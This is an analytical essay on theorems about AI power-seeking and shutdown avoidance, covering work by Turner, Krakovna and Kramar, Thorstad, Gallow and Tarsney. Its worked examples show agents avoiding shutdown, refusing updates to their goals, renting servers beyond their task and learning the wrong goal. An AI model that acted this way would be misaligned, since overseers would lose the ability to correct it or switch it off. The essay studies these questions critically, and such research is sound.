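The required competence can grow quickly, as a calculation shows. Suppose the polishing machine can finish in any of 100 places: the shutdown plate, three nearby rooms, and 96 rooms beyond a chain of ten junctions. Each junction has five exits, one leading onward and four leading back to the hall. A machine that passes all ten junctions can enter any of the 96 rooms. The rewards for the 100 places are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the machine receives only the reward for the place where it finishes.

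A full planner knows the whole building and can look any number of steps ahead. The best of the 100 places is equally likely to be any of them, so this planner finishes among the distant rooms in 96% of cases and shuts down in 1%. The percentages are the same for a machine that, instead of maximizing, picks a place at random and has the skill to get there.

A short-sighted planner also picks the best place it can find, but it cannot see past the junctions. It compares only four places, so it never aims for the 96 distant rooms that make the building rich. The theorem still applies to this planner, but only to the outcomes it can find, not to all the outcomes that exist. Its weakness does not make it indifferent to shutdown, which it chooses only 25% of the time.

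A machine that moves at random passes all ten junctions with probability 1 in 5¹⁰, or about once in 9.8 million tries. A learner that explores at random faces the same odds at first, because it cannot learn from a reward it has never received. With a million tries, its chance of getting through at least once is about 10%. With 100 million tries, which may be feasible in a fast simulator, success is almost certain. A narrow system can therefore acquire a long and specific skill without any insight, if its training is long enough.

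Better exploration can reduce the number of attempts from millions to about 50. A learner that records the furthest junction it has reached and returns there before trying another exit, as Go-Explore does, needs five attempts per junction on average. This depends on being able to go back, which is easier in a game than in the real world, where a machine that has broken something cannot return to the moment before. Ecoffet and colleagues let their algorithm make a simulated game deterministic while it searched for a solution, then trained a policy to carry out the solution reliably.

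Now suppose the owner installs a door that leads past all ten junctions in a single action. The following table gives the probability of finishing among the 96 distant rooms:

| Machine | Ten junctions | One action |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 96% | 96% |
| Short-sighted planner | 0% | 96% |
| Random mover, one try with five exits at each step | 0.00001% | 20% |

The door doesn't change the full planner's results, because that planner could already reach every room. With the door, the short-sighted planner gets the same results as the full planner, and its probability of choosing shutdown falls from 25% to 1%. The owner didn't change the short-sighted planner's program, but adding the door turned the problem into one it could solve.

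As on the uneven floor, the benefit depends on how well the planner can control where it ends up. Suppose instead that the door drops the planner in one of the 96 rooms at random, and that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Using the door is then worth about 0.5 on average. The planner should use it only when the plate and all three nearby rooms are worth less than that, which happens in about 6% of cases. It still chooses shutdown about 23% of the time.

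### Narrow systems with powerful tools

A tool can give a narrow system access to resources it lacks the competence to get on its own. Consider a program that converts videos and earns a point for each one it finishes. More servers would help it, but to get one without such a tool it would have to find a hosting company, open an account, arrange payment and install its own software. Each step takes many correct actions, and a program that knows only about video will not find them by chance.

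Suppose an engineer now adds a command that rents another server and connects it automatically. The program can then expand with a single action. If it learns by trial and error, it will probably try the command early in training, finish more videos as a result, and use the command more often. It does not need to know what a server is, because the engineer built the competence required to acquire resources into the command.

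A narrow system may still be able to act on an incentive. A developer who tests a program without a command that shortens the problem learns how well it can solve the long version, which may reveal very little about how well it can solve the short one. The relevant measure is the distance between the system's available actions and the outcomes that would serve its goal. Tools can reduce this distance suddenly, without further training of the system.

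The same example also shows how limited such competence is. The program can rent servers, but it has no command that would stop the finance department from closing the account. To keep its servers, it would again have to find a long sequence of actions outside its domain. One powerful tool therefore makes particular outcomes easy without giving a narrow system a general ability to gain or defend power.

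More tools do not always make a plan easier to find, because they also increase the number of wrong choices. With 20 tools, a plan that requires four particular calls in order is one of 160,000 possible sequences of that length. A system that tries sequences at random will rarely find it, whereas one that understands the tools' descriptions may find it at once. Broad competence therefore matters much more when the useful outcome requires a combination of tools than when a single call is enough.

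As with the route planner connected to the internet, a tool makes little difference unless it affects something the system's reward depends on. An operator deciding which tools need the most caution can therefore start with those that raise the score in one step. Requiring a person to approve each rental would again add steps before the score rises, unless the program can learn to get approval by asking more often.

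## Narrow goals and agents trained on a narrow task

As in Pac-Man, most of the goals the theorems count assign unrelated rewards to almost identical states, so very few are narrow. Suppose a delivery company scores its planning program by the number of parcels delivered. Every state with 40 delivered parcels then gets the same reward, whatever the weather and wherever the vans are. Most possible goals may therefore favour staying active even if most of the goals available to the company do not.

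### Rewards that depend on features

Turner took up this problem in 2022. Suppose the reward depends only on a few features of each state, such as the number of parcels delivered or the litres of fuel left:

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature, and each α is a weight that the designer chooses. We reshuffle these weights, as we did the item values in Montezuma's Revenge, instead of the rewards of single states.

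In Turner's first example, an agent on a small board can go left or right and stop on any square it reaches. The left side has a blank square and a triangle, and the right side has a blank square, a circle and a star. If every square had its own reward, the best square would be on the right in three cases out of five. If the reward depends only on the shape, and a blank square is worth 0, there are three weights to reshuffle. The agent should then go right if the highest weight is on the circle or the star, which is true of two arrangements in three. (If all the weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square and can go either way.) In this example, narrowing the goal strengthens the tendency to go right.

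In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's coordinates, so the reward is α₁x + α₂y. The agent starts at (0, 0). On the left it can stop at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and on the right at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides have the same layout, so one might expect at least half of every orbit to favour the right. Some examples show that this is wrong:

| Weights on x and y | Best reward on the left | Best reward on the right | Better side |
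|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| −1 and −1 | 2 | −1 | Left |
| 3 and −1 | −2 | 3 | Right |
| −1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | Right |
| −3 and 1 | 3 | −2 | Left |
| 1 and −3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Swapping the two weights turns the third row into the fourth and the fifth into the sixth, but the better side stays the same. Swapping leaves the first two rows unchanged. The right side is therefore better throughout some orbits and the left side throughout others.

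Turner's condition for the tendency to carry over is that relabeling the squares and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features first and then relabeling those. The condition holds for shapes, because swapping the triangle's square with the circle's has the same effect as swapping the words "triangle" and "circle". It fails for coordinates, because we have to turn the board by 180 degrees to match the left squares with the right ones. That reverses the sign of both coordinates, which exchanging x for y cannot do.

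A more general version covers any set of goals a designer might choose. Each reshuffling in the proof must turn any goal in the set that favours the smaller group of options into another goal in the set. The coordinate board would meet this condition if we also counted every goal with both signs reversed, and equally many goals would then favour each side.

With a narrow goal, extra options may not make shutdown any less likely. Suppose the polishing machine's power plate is one metre west of the hall, and there are 100 places to stop to the east, a metre apart. If each of the 101 places had its own independent reward, the plate would be the best place in one case out of 101. But if the reward is a single weight multiplied by the distance east, the machine should go to the far end when the weight is positive and onto the plate when it is negative. If both signs are equally likely, the machine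 shuts down half the time, however long the hall is.

But designers rarely choose the sign at random. Turner considered a program that learns to play StarCraft II, a strategy game about gathering resources and building armies, and whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a well-trained program gathers that resource, which it cannot do if it loses early. If all the weights are negative, the program throws its resources away, after which losing does not affect its reward. If all the weights are zero, the program learns nothing from training. A commenter objected that a player with a huge stock to get rid of might first cripple its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but not in ordinary StarCraft, where players start with little.

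Turner reasoned through these cases without training any programs, but the conclusion seems right. If a designer tells a system to get as much as possible of something that takes time to collect, that goal gives us a better reason to expect an incentive to stay active than any count over all goals can. The incentive lasts only as long as the collecting does. If a program is scored on its resources at the end of a game, that goal gives it no incentive to affect what happens afterwards.

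### Goals about the outcome and goals about the route

What a goal may depend on can decide the result even when the environment stays the same. Turner's *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* considers an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies" and can no longer affect the image. We can work out a small case with four pixels and three moves, and compare dying with flipping the second pixel first:

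- If the goal can depend on the whole sequence of images, dying leads to one sequence and the alternative to 16. In every orbit, at least 16 times as many goals favour the alternative.
- If the goal can depend only on the final image and on whether the agent is alive, the figure falls to seven, because several sequences end in the same image.
- If the goal can also depend on the agent's own moves, including the useless ones it makes after dying, each choice leads to 16 histories and the tendency disappears.

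The last case has the same structure as the log of button presses that continued after shutdown. An agent with a typical goal of that kind would appear to twitch at random, because it would care about its movements for their own sake.

A comment on the post describes a real narrow system with a goal much like those in the full count. Beal and Smith studied a chess engine that gave each position it considered a random score. Versions that searched more deeply still consistently beat versions that searched less deeply, because they chose moves that gave their pieces more mobility. Suppose one line of play leaves the engine with 30 legal moves and another leaves it with five. If all 35 resulting positions have independent random scores, there is a six in seven chance that the highest score is among the 30.

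This engine has no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and its goal is meaningless, yet it keeps its options open. That is good evidence that a narrow optimizer can show the tendency the theorems describe. The options it preserves are all chess moves, however, and it preserves them only when it searches ahead, since an engine that scores only the positions after its next move doesn't favor mobility.

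### Goals that fit the training

So far we have assumed that a designer writes the agent's goal. A trained agent learns its goal from training, and an agent trained on a narrow task may learn a different goal from the one its designer intended. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) applied the retargetability theorem to this case.

We can divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in the visited states was optimal under it. For instance, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a level may have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. Many goals are compatible because training gives no information about the rewards of unvisited states, so we can reshuffle those rewards and still have a compatible goal.

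The trained agent is now in a new state where one action shuts it down and others let it continue. Shutting down earns the reward of the shutdown state once and nothing afterwards. Continuing may take the agent to a recurrent state, which it can keep revisiting forever. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, counted as in a visit distribution except that the agent's first step is not discounted.

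The state qualifies for the theorem if V is greater than 1, so that repeated visits count for more than the single visit to shutdown.

The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a qualifying state. Suppose V is 3, shutdown has a reward of 0.8, the qualifying state has a reward of 0.2 and every other new state has a reward of 0. Shutting down is worth 0.8 and continuing is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so this goal favours shutdown. After the swap, shutting down is worth 0.2 and continuing is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The swap reverses the preference of any goal that favours shutdown, ties aside. Such a goal must give shutdown a higher reward than the qualifying state, and the swap moves the higher reward to the state the agent can visit repeatedly.

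Each qualifying state has one such swap, and each swap puts the high reward in a different place. With n qualifying states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore implies that at least n/(n+1) of the reshuffled goals avoid shutdown. For nine qualifying states, that is at least 90%.

The 90% bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Of the ten goals that give a reward of 1 to one place and 0 to the rest, exactly one favours shutdown. For goals that spread reward more evenly, the tendency to avoid shutdown can be far stronger than the bound. Suppose the agent can enter any of the nine other states on its first step and stay there, γ is 0.9, and the ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Staying in a state is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times each of the others, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

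### How far-sighted the agent must be

Turner and colleagues had to set γ to 1 for their main result about shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar need much less. Suppose the agent first reaches a recurrent state after k steps and then stays there. The discounted number of visits is

V = γ^(k−1) + γ^k + γ^(k+1) + … = γ^(k−1)/(1−γ)

This is greater than 1, and the state qualifies, if

γ^(k−1) > 1 − γ

For a state that the agent reaches in two steps, the condition is γ > 1 − γ, so γ must exceed 0.5. For longer journeys we can solve the equation numerically:

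| Steps to reach the state | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.725 |
| 20 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

With γ at 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, any state within 459 steps qualifies if the agent can stay there. If each step is a tenth of a second, 459 steps take about 46 seconds, so an agent can meet the requirement without planning months or years ahead.

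The number of qualifying states also grows with γ. An agent might have three places to stay within five steps and 96 more 20 steps away. With γ at 0.8, only the three qualify, and the theorem guarantees that 75% of the reshuffled goals avoid shutdown. With γ at 0.9, all 99 qualify and the guarantee rises to 99%.

### Whether shutdown pays once or for ever

The requirement is mild largely because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward at every step forever, as it would in any other state where it stayed.

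The polishing machine's goal gave the kitchen a reward of 1 and shutdown a reward of 0.6, and going to the kitchen was optimal only when γ was above 0.6. If the shutdown reward is received only once, rolling onto the shutdown plate is worth 0.6γ and the kitchen is still worth γ²/(1−γ), so the kitchen is optimal for any γ above 0.375.

The result also depends on whether rewards are positive, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or enter a single room on its first step and stay there. If the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it should shut down in 5% of cases. Subtracting 1 from both rewards puts them between −1 and 0. The agent should then shut down in 95% of cases, because it would receive a negative reward at every step if it stayed but only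 once if it shut down. If it received the shutdown reward at every step too, the figure would be 50% both before and after the subtraction.

Programmers often give an agent a small negative reward for each step to make it finish quickly. An agent that learned such a goal could have good reason to end its task by any available route. We can't rule this out by counting the goals we get from reshuffling the rewards, because negative rewards stay negative when reshuffled.

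Which model is right depends on what the goal concerns. Training commonly ends when an agent reaches a terminal state, and no further rewards follow, so a single reward at shutdown is a natural way to model the training score. But suppose the machine's goal is to have the hall floor clean for as many hours as possible. If the machine switches itself off in a locked and spotless building, the floor stays clean and the goal is still being met. A model that rewards shutdown only once assigns no value to anything that happens after the agent stops, so part of the incentive to stay active comes from the modeller's choice rather than from the building or the training.

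### A new situation with no way back

The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot reach any of its training states from the new situation, which Krakovna and Kramar describe as a significant change of circumstances. This assumption fits a narrowly trained agent moved into a wider world, such as a polishing machine that learned its job in one building and now works in another.

The assumption lets the swaps leave the training behaviour optimal. Suppose the machine always chose the kitchen over the workshop in training. If it could return to the old building, a swap might give the workshop a higher reward than the kitchen. A machine with that goal would have behaved differently in training, so the goal isn't compatible with the training behaviour and we cannot count it.

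The agent must also have been unable to collect the new building's rewards during training, or those rewards would not be free to vary. If a door to the building had stood open throughout training, ignoring it would have been a mistake under a goal that put a huge reward behind it.

Like the earlier counts, this one depends on how the modeller describes the states. If every state includes the date, no agent can return to a training state, so the assumption holds automatically. But then we also cannot infer anything from training about the rewards of any future state. Even after training a machine on clean floors for years, we would not know whether it would value clean floors tomorrow.

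Goals that depend on features avoid this absurd result, but the theorem's conclusion may not hold for them. Suppose the machine learned in training to stop on red squares rather than blue ones. In the new building, the shutdown plate is red and nine other stopping places are blue. If each place can have its own reward, at least 90% of the reshuffled goals lead the machine to avoid the plate. If rewards can depend only on colour, every goal compatible with training ranks red above blue. A far-sighted machine should then choose the plate under all of these goals if it keeps receiving the shutdown reward for ever. If it receives that reward only once, γ is 0.8, and the rewards for the two colours are uniform between 0 and 1, subject to red being higher, it should still choose the plate in one case out of five.

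Reversing the colours would make the agent avoid shutdown under every compatible goal. The agent's behaviour in a new place therefore depends on which features that place shares with the training environment. A theorem that treats the new states as unrelated to the old ones leaves out this information.

Much practical testing concerns smaller changes in circumstances. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. It focuses on shutdown because people could limit the damage from other kinds of power-seeking if they could switch the system off as soon as they noticed a problem. This approach suits an operator who has tested a machine in one building and wants to use it in a similar one, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers a move to a place about which the tests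 provide no information.

### Whether training produces such a goal

Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge their assumptions and invite others to relax them. Two of these assumptions concern what training does. The first is that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The second is that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the second assumption "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and identifies it as the step from counting goals to predicting that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* criticises the theorem more broadly for replacing one idealisation, that the agent is optimal, with another, that its goal is training-compatible.

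Turner rejected both assumptions in a discussion of the paper, citing a network that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes and tended to head for that corner in new ones. If every goal compatible with its training were equally likely, this behaviour would be extremely unlikely, since most of those goals reward arbitrary squares in an unfamiliar maze.

Krakovna agreed that the set of compatible goals does not, in general, predict how a network will behave in new situations, but replied that it can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown, because goals that disagree about almost everything else may agree about that. This reply is reasonable if the goals that training produces are typical of the set in this respect. With the red plate they would not be, because a learner that attends to colour would shut down no matter how many state-by-state goals favoured staying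 on.

Another participant argued that a network can learn a goal without containing anything like a reward function, as long as its behaviour is optimal for some reward function that fits the training. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, so knowing that it exists does little to help predict behaviour in advance. Krakovna suggested that an agent might learn several compatible goals and pursue different ones in different situations, and thought the theorem's random draw could cover this. She added that the result was not meant for language models.

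An even draw also conflicts with the idea that training favours simple goals. In the comments on *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, someone asked whether the power-seeking results would still hold if simpler goals were more likely. In a standard version of that assumption, each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. One commenter defended the results by arguing that a reshuffled goal is hardly more complex than the original, because we can describe it as the original plus a swap. But specifying one swap out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. Each reshuffled goal is then about a thousandth as likely as the original, and all 1,000 together are no more likely than the original alone. The description must also include enough about the environment to identify the swaps. If that takes only 20 more bits, the combined probability falls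 to about a millionth of the original's.

The commenter withdrew the defence. Under this weighting, the swaps no longer prove that most of the probability lies with goals that avoid shutdown. That does not make goals that favour shutdown more likely, since many other simple goals may avoid it.

The proof also compares optimal policies in the new situation, so it assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally in a place it has never seen. This assumption matters at least as much for narrow optimizers, because narrow training makes an agent more likely to meet an unfamiliar situation but less likely to act optimally in it. A polishing machine that memorised one building may have no useful rule for the next, and whatever it does there may have little to do with its goal. The theorem applies much better to a system that can plan well in unfamiliar surroundings, even if its training,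 and possibly its goal, is narrow.

### Turner's reassessment

The doubts about learned goals also affect the original theorems, and Turner has become a stern critic of them. In 2022, Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, in which rewards control how training adjusts a network's parameters. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which probably concerned rubbish and bins, but it does not automatically give the robot the goal of getting button presses. On this view, a reward function is a tool for shaping an agent, whose eventual goal may be quite different from maximising reward.

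In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* saying that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. In the discussion with Krakovna, Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work and said that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) calls both papers irrelevant counting arguments.

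Turner's criticism is that the theorems describe optimal policies for a reward function, while readers want to know about the systems that training produces. Turner has not found an error in the proofs, and still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for an agent that plans with its own utility function, defined over the outcomes it represents. If so, the relevant environment is the agent's model of the world. If a narrow planner represents only four possible destinations in a building that contains a hundred, only those four count when the theorems are applied to it.

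Turner has not ruled out power-seeking by advanced AI. In the same discussion, Turner still expected systems that pursue goals to show instrumental convergence and called the probability of power-seeking "reasonably large", but found no valid argument for it in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. In the 2024 essay, Turner is concerned about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

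Others dispute how far the point about reward extends. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms to consider. Turner accepts that an idealised agent that searches for the actions with the most reward does optimise reward. Many narrow optimizers work similarly. A route planner with an explicit cost function uses it to compare routes each time it runs, so nobody has to guess what goal it learned. The theorems treat a score as the agent's goal, which is much less objectionable for such systems.

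Turner has since raised his estimate of the probability that language models will come to optimise reward directly, because they already know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 argument therefore seems strongest for narrow agents that start reinforcement learning with no knowledge of the world, since they have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen.

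Before changing position, Turner defended the study of optimal behaviour against a critic who thought it misguided. The critic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power and is a different kind of thing from skill. For example, the critic said, a person can know almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft and still be confident that AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft program, will not take over the world. Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy, so anyone who thinks a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should be able to explain what keeps it safe. Turner added that an agent need not be perfect to notice that it can achieve more by staying switched on.

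The critic pointed out that these proofs cover almost none of the large networks in use. Turner later conceded the point and wrote that ignoring it had made the work much less useful.

That concession may go too far. The AlphaStar example is convincing because the program has no short route from playing StarCraft to taking over anything. The video-conversion program could rent a server with a single command, and its optimal policy does so. An operator who has worked this out will not be reassured if the program rents nothing in its first month. Before training continues, the operator can remove the command or penalize the program for each server it rents.

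## Whether counting possible goals predicts what an agent will do

Turner came to doubt that training gives systems the kind of goal the theorems describe. Several philosophers grant for the sake of argument that an artificial agent has goals and pursues them rationally, and ask how much we could then learn about its behaviour by counting possible goals.

### From useful to pursued

An argument for AI catastrophe needs more than the claims that power would help with most goals and that most intelligent agents would pursue it. It also needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values to a point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Hardly any people try to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

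Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems support a premise about shutdown avoidance rather than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which was supposed to show that many agents will have dangerous goals. The usual argument for catastrophe uses shutdown avoidance to answer the objection that people could switch off a system that began to pursue a dangerous goal. This answer assumes that the agent already has such a goal. An agent that wants only to save the whales also has a reason to stay switched on, so avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent's goal is dangerous.

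This seems right as a criticism of the argument for catastrophe, but the claim about narrow optimizers requires much less to be true. A warehouse robot that avoids its off switch is a problem for its operator whether or not it has any plans against humanity.

Turner and colleagues might try to show that avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe by arguing that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. But an agent that values its options will not necessarily do whatever it takes to protect them. They might instead point out that optimal agents tend to seek POWER. Thorstad replies that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

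Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

### Reshuffled values

Thorstad's most important objection concerns the reshuffling itself. He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment with these values:

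| | Shutdown | Start | Left gate | L1 | L2 | Right gate | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown and R2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Shutdown and L1 swapped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent shuts down with the original values, goes right with those in the second row, and goes left with those in the third.

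These eight numbers can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For a far-sighted agent, shutdown is the only best ending in 321 of them, some other ending is better in 1,210, and shutdown ties for best in 149. Most reshufflings therefore avoid shutdown, by nearly four to one, but the agent with the original values shuts down every time. Thorstad calls reshuffling "motivationally inert" because an agent's choice depends only on the values it has, not on those it might have had.

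In an earlier working paper, Thorstad considers two ways to connect the count with behaviour. If the agent is unsure of its own reward function, the probabilities it assigns already express that uncertainty, so counting reshufflings adds nothing. Alternatively, the count could describe what might easily have happened if the designers or the training environment had been slightly different. This reading could support a prediction, but only with evidence that the reshuffled values could easily have arisen.

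Thorstad's example of an old lady crossing the street shows why we cannot assume that counting possible goals predicts what an agent will do. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her. Some people may have such values, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have been one of them, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping has the highest value in only six of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, so three-quarters of them favour a crime. Yet adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one.

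The example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. It shows that a result that holds for most reshufflings of an agent's goals is not by itself evidence about any particular agent. Whether training an AI system resembles a decent upbringing is a separate empirical question. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent's goals are drawn uniformly from those compatible with its training. This is one attempt to say which other values an agent could easily have had, and it has its own difficulties.

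### Moral learning in narrow systems

Thorstad expects advanced systems' values to be far from the harmful reshufflings because these systems can learn about morality. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

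This is good evidence that the model can recognise the relevant reasons, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with access to real laboratories, since the model's answer had no consequences. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in the working paper.

The forklift-scheduling program has neither moral understanding nor moral motivation, and it may represent people only as obstacles. Thorstad says that, without further argument, the case for dangerous power-seeking covers only agents with severe deficits in moral understanding or motivation. Most narrow optimizers have such deficits, so his appeal to moral learning gives no reason to think they are safe.

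He also objects that arguments for catastrophe often describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. This objection has little force here either, because a narrow optimizer lacks both abilities. Its lack of skill and suitable actions protects people from it.

Thorstad notes that many known cases of agents learning the wrong goal, like the one that collected keys, involve very simple systems, so narrow optimizers could have the same problem. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and then deforested new environments.

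His point about where values come from still applies to narrow systems. Somebody usually writes the forklift program's score, and other people can read it, so the reshufflings that matter are the ones people make by mistake. If a clerk swaps two columns in a table of penalties, the program might receive the penalty for blocking a fire exit as its penalty for a late delivery, and vice versa. This would reshuffle the program's values, and it could easily happen. But clerks don't make all swaps equally often, and they probably leave a penalty out more often than they swap two. A count that gives every reshuffling the same weight would therefore be a poor guide to these errors.

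### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow treats a superintelligent agent's desires, for the sake of argument, as a random draw and asks what follows. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome. Before we know anything about the agent, each outcome's number has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall above or below that value, and is independent of the numbers for other outcomes. An option counts as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than if every option were equally likely, so with ten options the probability must exceed 10%.

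Unlike Turner and colleagues, Gallow assumes that different options always lead to different outcomes, because the agent may care about how it gets its results. For example, a system that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to collect more computers. Gallow calls decisions in which every option has a different outcome "grand world" decisions.

In a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. It chooses an option only if it prefers it to every alternative, so no option can have more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Gallow also proves that when there are n options, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance. With three options, each has between a 25% and a 50% chance.

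Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option is worth an average of several outcomes, and averages of independent numbers tend to be middling, so such an option is less often the best available (and less often the worst). Suppose the agent's desires follow a normal distribution and it has three options:

| Option | Chance that it is the best |
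|---|---|
| One outcome for certain | 37.5% |
| An even chance of two outcomes | 32.4% |
| An even chance of three outcomes | 30.1% |

Gallow's own illustration has similar figures of 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias is small here but can be much larger with many options. An option with a certain outcome can have almost a 50% chance of being chosen over 99 alternatives if their outcomes are uncertain enough. But the bias does not clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. New technology and self-improvement often make the future harder to predict, in which case the bias would make an agent less likely to pursue them.

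Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose a robot will later choose between red and blue paint, but can first install an update that will make it choose red. If it cares only about the colour, it has a reason to refuse the update when it prefers blue, which is half the time, and no reason to install it otherwise. If it also cares about whether it has installed the update, installing leads to one outcome (updated and red), while refusing lets it choose the better of two (not updated, and either colour). If the utilities of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, refusing is best two-thirds of the time.

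The same reasoning produces a bias towards having more choices later, and this bias can be very strong. In Gallow's example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are 100 prizes and the agent values them independently, it should wait on the first day 99% of the time, just as most drivers should pass the first parking place on the one-way street.

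But an agent with this bias may still take great risks with its life. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. If it can play up to ten rounds and picks its plan in advance, it has eleven possible plans, from stopping immediately to playing all ten rounds. If each plan is equally likely, the agent seeks further choices by playing at least once in 91% of cases, and it dies in about 53% of all cases.

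Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

### Objections to the random draw

A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that this conclusion did not follow, because none of the models included an action like gaining resources or improving one's own intelligence. The commenter suggested modelling a long series of decisions in which the agent can gather resources early and use them later to control the outcome more precisely. In such a model, most random goals would seem to favour gathering resources.

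Gallow replied that the results cover every decision, including decisions of this kind, where two biases oppose each other. More plans begin by gaining power than by doing without it, which favours gaining power. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

In a simple case, an agent can either take one of three prizes now, each with a guaranteed result, or spend a day collecting tools and then carry out one of twelve projects. The values it places on the outcomes are independent and normally distributed, and no two options share an outcome.

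| Result of each project | Chance that collecting tools is best |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 80% |
| An even chance of two outcomes | 65% |
| An even chance of four outcomes | 49% |

Either bias can be stronger, depending on how well the agent can control what it does with the tools. This supports Gallow's reply, but it also supports the commenter's main point, since most random agents favor resources with predictable effects. A narrow optimizer's resources often have such effects. For example, the video-conversion program's extra server only converts more videos.

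Another commenter questioned the assumption that an agent's desires about different outcomes are independent. We would expect an agent to value two outcomes similarly if they share most of their features.

This affects only some of Gallow's results. The claim that either of two options is equally likely to be preferred still holds as long as every set of desires is as likely as its exact reverse. That condition isn't enough to establish the bias towards more choices. If the 99 later prizes are identical scarves that the agent values alike, it should wait only half the time, because the extra copies don't make waiting more likely, as in the Dreamland problem.

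### Four definitions of power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis and tries to state what is true in it. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. His random agent maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. He does not assume that the utilities are independent.

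Tarsney then defines four ways in which position X can give an agent more power than position Y, and proves how reliably a random agent chooses X when it must pick one of the two:

| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | X is more likely |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and also lets the agent adjust each one slightly in any direction | X is certain |
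| Permuted inclusion | X meets the test for inclusion once we relabel the outcomes | X is at least as likely |
| Permuted interiority | X meets the test for interiority once we relabel the outcomes | X is more likely |

In the second row, "certain" means a probability of 1.

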